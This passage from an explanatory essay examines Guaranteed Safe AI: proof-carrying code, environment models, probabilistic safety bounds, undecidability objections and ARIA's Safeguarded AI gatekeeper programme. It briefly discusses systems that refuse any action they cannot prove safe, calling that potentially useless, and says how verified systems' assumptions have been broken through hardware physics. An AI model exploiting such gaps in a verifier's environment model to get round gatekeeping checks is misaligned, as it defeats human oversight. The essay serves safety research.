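| Environment model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | People's intuitive judgements of the system | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | A complete account of everything people might want |
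| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A search that would eventually try every input | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

A proof that failure is impossible is the special case in which the proved limit on the chance of failure is zero. One system can also combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a much looser model of the people around it.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

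Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. However intelligent a system becomes, they write, it can't prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Their plan has three steps:

1. AI discovers how to do a task, probably with the help of neural networks.
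2. AI rewrites the method as *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a proof that it meets its specification.
3. Hardware checks the proof and refuses to run any program without one.

They would extend such checks to much of the world's infrastructure. A terrorist who wanted to spread a virus would need design software, computer chips, a DNA synthesiser and drones, none of which would operate without a proof of safety.

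If a guarantee means a proof, then only proofs can give guarantees, by definition. That doesn't settle whether anyone can obtain the proofs, or whether other methods could make AI safe enough. "Provably impossible" also means impossible according to the environment model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had assumed would work as designed. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs to the hardware, but those proofs would also need assumptions about how the physical device behaves.

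### Obstacles in the physical world

A proof works on symbols, so somebody first has to describe the relevant part of the world in symbols. Biology has no complete set of rules from which anyone could derive whether a new DNA sequence would harm people. Physicists have equations that seem to cover nearly everything in ordinary life, but nobody can use them to simulate a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to show all its effects.

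Even perfect rules would need data about the present state of the world. In 2024, a team that included Google researchers published a detailed map of about a millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from observations and allowing cautiously for what remains unknown.

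The third obstacle is that a proof about the physical world applies only to an approximation of it, often for a short time. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check that bugs would not make its software fail. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, which also depended on the hardware and the Martian atmosphere.

Dalrymple and colleagues would include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the environment model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy is provably safe in the model for n steps, then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

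(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in 10,000 and each step takes a second. The guaranteed probability of safety is about 70% for an hour and 0.02% for a day. The system may be far safer than that, since an error in the model doesn't always cause harm, but the proof is no evidence of that. Somebody also has to estimate ε from observations. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. That helps if somebody has noticed and corrected the model's errors in the meantime.

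Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, makes a more general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but he thinks Guaranteed Safe AI only moves the problem to showing that the environment model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. Kidney exchange supports his point, because most of the planned transplants fell through even though the selection was proven optimal.

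Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that an environment model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, since regulators and other outsiders can then dispute it, but it doesn't show that the model will be accurate enough for a guarantee.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker, because the system's knowledge might exist only in its weights, in a form that can't be used in a proof. A proof of safety also has to cover every plan the system might try, while an attacker needs only one that works.

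### What the replies answer

One reply is that people can design systems to be verifiable. Nobody can yet verify a large language model's decisions, but people don't have to put one in control of a DNA synthesiser. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because those are too messy to verify easily. This answers the objection that AI systems are too complex for proofs, but it doesn't help with the human body, which nobody designed. Verifiable systems may also perform worse. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

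Another reply is that a proof can set limits on what a system does without simulating it. Suppose a one-kilogram weight slides on a table, attached to a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. Somebody pulls the weight 10 centimetres from its resting position and lets go.

1. At the start, the energy stored in the spring is ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 joules.
2. Friction can only reduce the total energy.
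3. The energy of motion, ½v², can therefore never exceed 0.5 joules, so the speed v never exceeds 1 metre per second.

The limit holds forever, and we don't need to know how strong the friction is. Where such an argument exists, we can cover long periods without computing every detail, and we need much less data. But somebody has to find a suitable quantity, like the energy here, and nobody knows of one that would separate harmful DNA from harmless DNA.

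A narrower specification for DNA synthesis can leave out most of the biology. Dalrymple and colleagues include synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the easier early goals. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of prohibited sequences. A stricter machine could require a regulator's digital signature for every sequence. The list would miss a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to include, and a regulator could mistakenly approve one. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. That system would need biological knowledge that checking against a list does not require.

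The third reply is that a system can refuse to take any action it cannot prove safe. Gaps in the rules or the data would then lead to refusals instead of accidents. This answers the first two objections with respect to safety, but it may make the system useless. A chatbot that had to prove its advice harmless would hardly ever answer, because the effect of advice depends on who reads it and what they do with it. Refusing to act, like any other fallback, also has to be safe.

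Refusal doesn't resolve Hatfield-Dodds's objection either. If the environment model is wrong, an action can be provably safe in the model but harmful in reality, and the system will carry it out.

These replies work best for computer security. Proving that a program resists certain attacks requires a model of the program, the computer it runs on and the inputs an attacker can send. Proving that the program can't damage anything else would require a model of everything it can reach, including undiscovered faults in other people's software.

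### What undecidability results rule out

Another objection is that mathematics itself forbids general proofs of safety. It usually relies on Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which concerns properties of what programs do, such as "never sends the launch command". If some programs have the property and others don't, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. For the launch command, the argument goes like this:

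1. Suppose a checker S always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program Q that runs P without letting it send anything, and then sends the launch command.
3. Q sends the command exactly when P finishes, so S's answer about Q would tell us whether P ever finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P. So S can't exist.

The theorem rules out a checker that finishes and gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs, such as the two-line proof that the loan rule is monotonic. A checker can also return "unknown" for programs it can't settle, and an operator can decline to run those. Programmers who want approval can then write programs that the checker can handle. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle examine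 them all, although there are usually too many for this to be practical.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) offers a newer argument. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record is likely to produce it.

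Hasan lets x be the record of one AI decision, including the input, the output and the policy that the output must follow. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. He proves that for any sound proof system, once n is large enough, the system can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n". If it could, a short program could search through the proofs until it found such a statement, and then output x. For large n that program would be shorter than n, so K(x) could not be greater than n.

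The theorem concerns proving that a decision is both compliant and highly complex, and the obstacle is proving the complexity. It doesn't show, as he concludes, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions of high complexity. For example, if the policy is that the output must begin with a 0, a checker can certify every compliant decision by reading the first digit, however complex the rest of the record is.

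Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision, which is sensible and is how certificates work. But this doesn't avoid his conclusion, because if a proof system had no proof that a certain decision complied, there would be nothing to attach.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has tried to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice. Its programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple (2024), the programme's first director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. He proposed a "gatekeeper" workflow in which people and AI would together write the environment model and the specification. Another AI would search for a proof that an autonomous system met the specification, and operators would deploy the system only if the proof passed a checker.

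One example specification set a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that the system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. A system that does nothing meets this limit, so the plan also called for specifications of success at the task.

The programme had three technical areas, each meant to challenge a sceptical claim:

- *Scaffolding* would provide tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. The sceptical claim was that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.
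- *Machine learning* would train a controller that provably met its specification and outperformed uncertified ones in simulation. The claim was that such training could never be economically competitive.
- *Applications* would put a system into real use, for example to balance an electricity grid. The claim was that nobody would adopt one.

ARIA (2025) planned to give a single organisation £18 million for the whole machine-learning area, but cancelled the area later that year, before choosing a recipient. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the area was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. He also thought the programme would more likely than not select none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to the tools.

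The new programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a second reason for the change. Nora Ammann, who has since become the programme's director, explains there that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The cancellation ended the part of the programme designed to test whether training a provably safe controller could compete, and that question is still open. Given these reasons, the cancellation doesn't show that such training is infeasible.

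The first application is now cybersecurity, where the environment is easier to model. In an earlier American military research programme, HACMS, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. Verifying large systems this way used to take too much work, and ARIA hopes that AI will reduce it. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet.

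Ammann also writes in the thesis that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the remaining risk lies there. A checker will still reject a faulty proof, but it can't determine whether a specification that AI helped to write is what people need. The programme is therefore developing runtime monitors and tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit from AI still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann's letter to potential applicants, adds that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems remains "genuinely hard".

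Some early application work has produced models but not yet a system with a guarantee. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. For cybersecurity, ARIA (2026) invited applications from teams to build verified defences and, separately, from a red team to attack them. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists funding of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each defending team and £2 million to £3 million for the red team. A red team is useful here because it can look for attacks that the proofs' assumptions leave out. Applications closed on 1 July 2026, and ARIA does not appear to have announced the winners or any results by early October.
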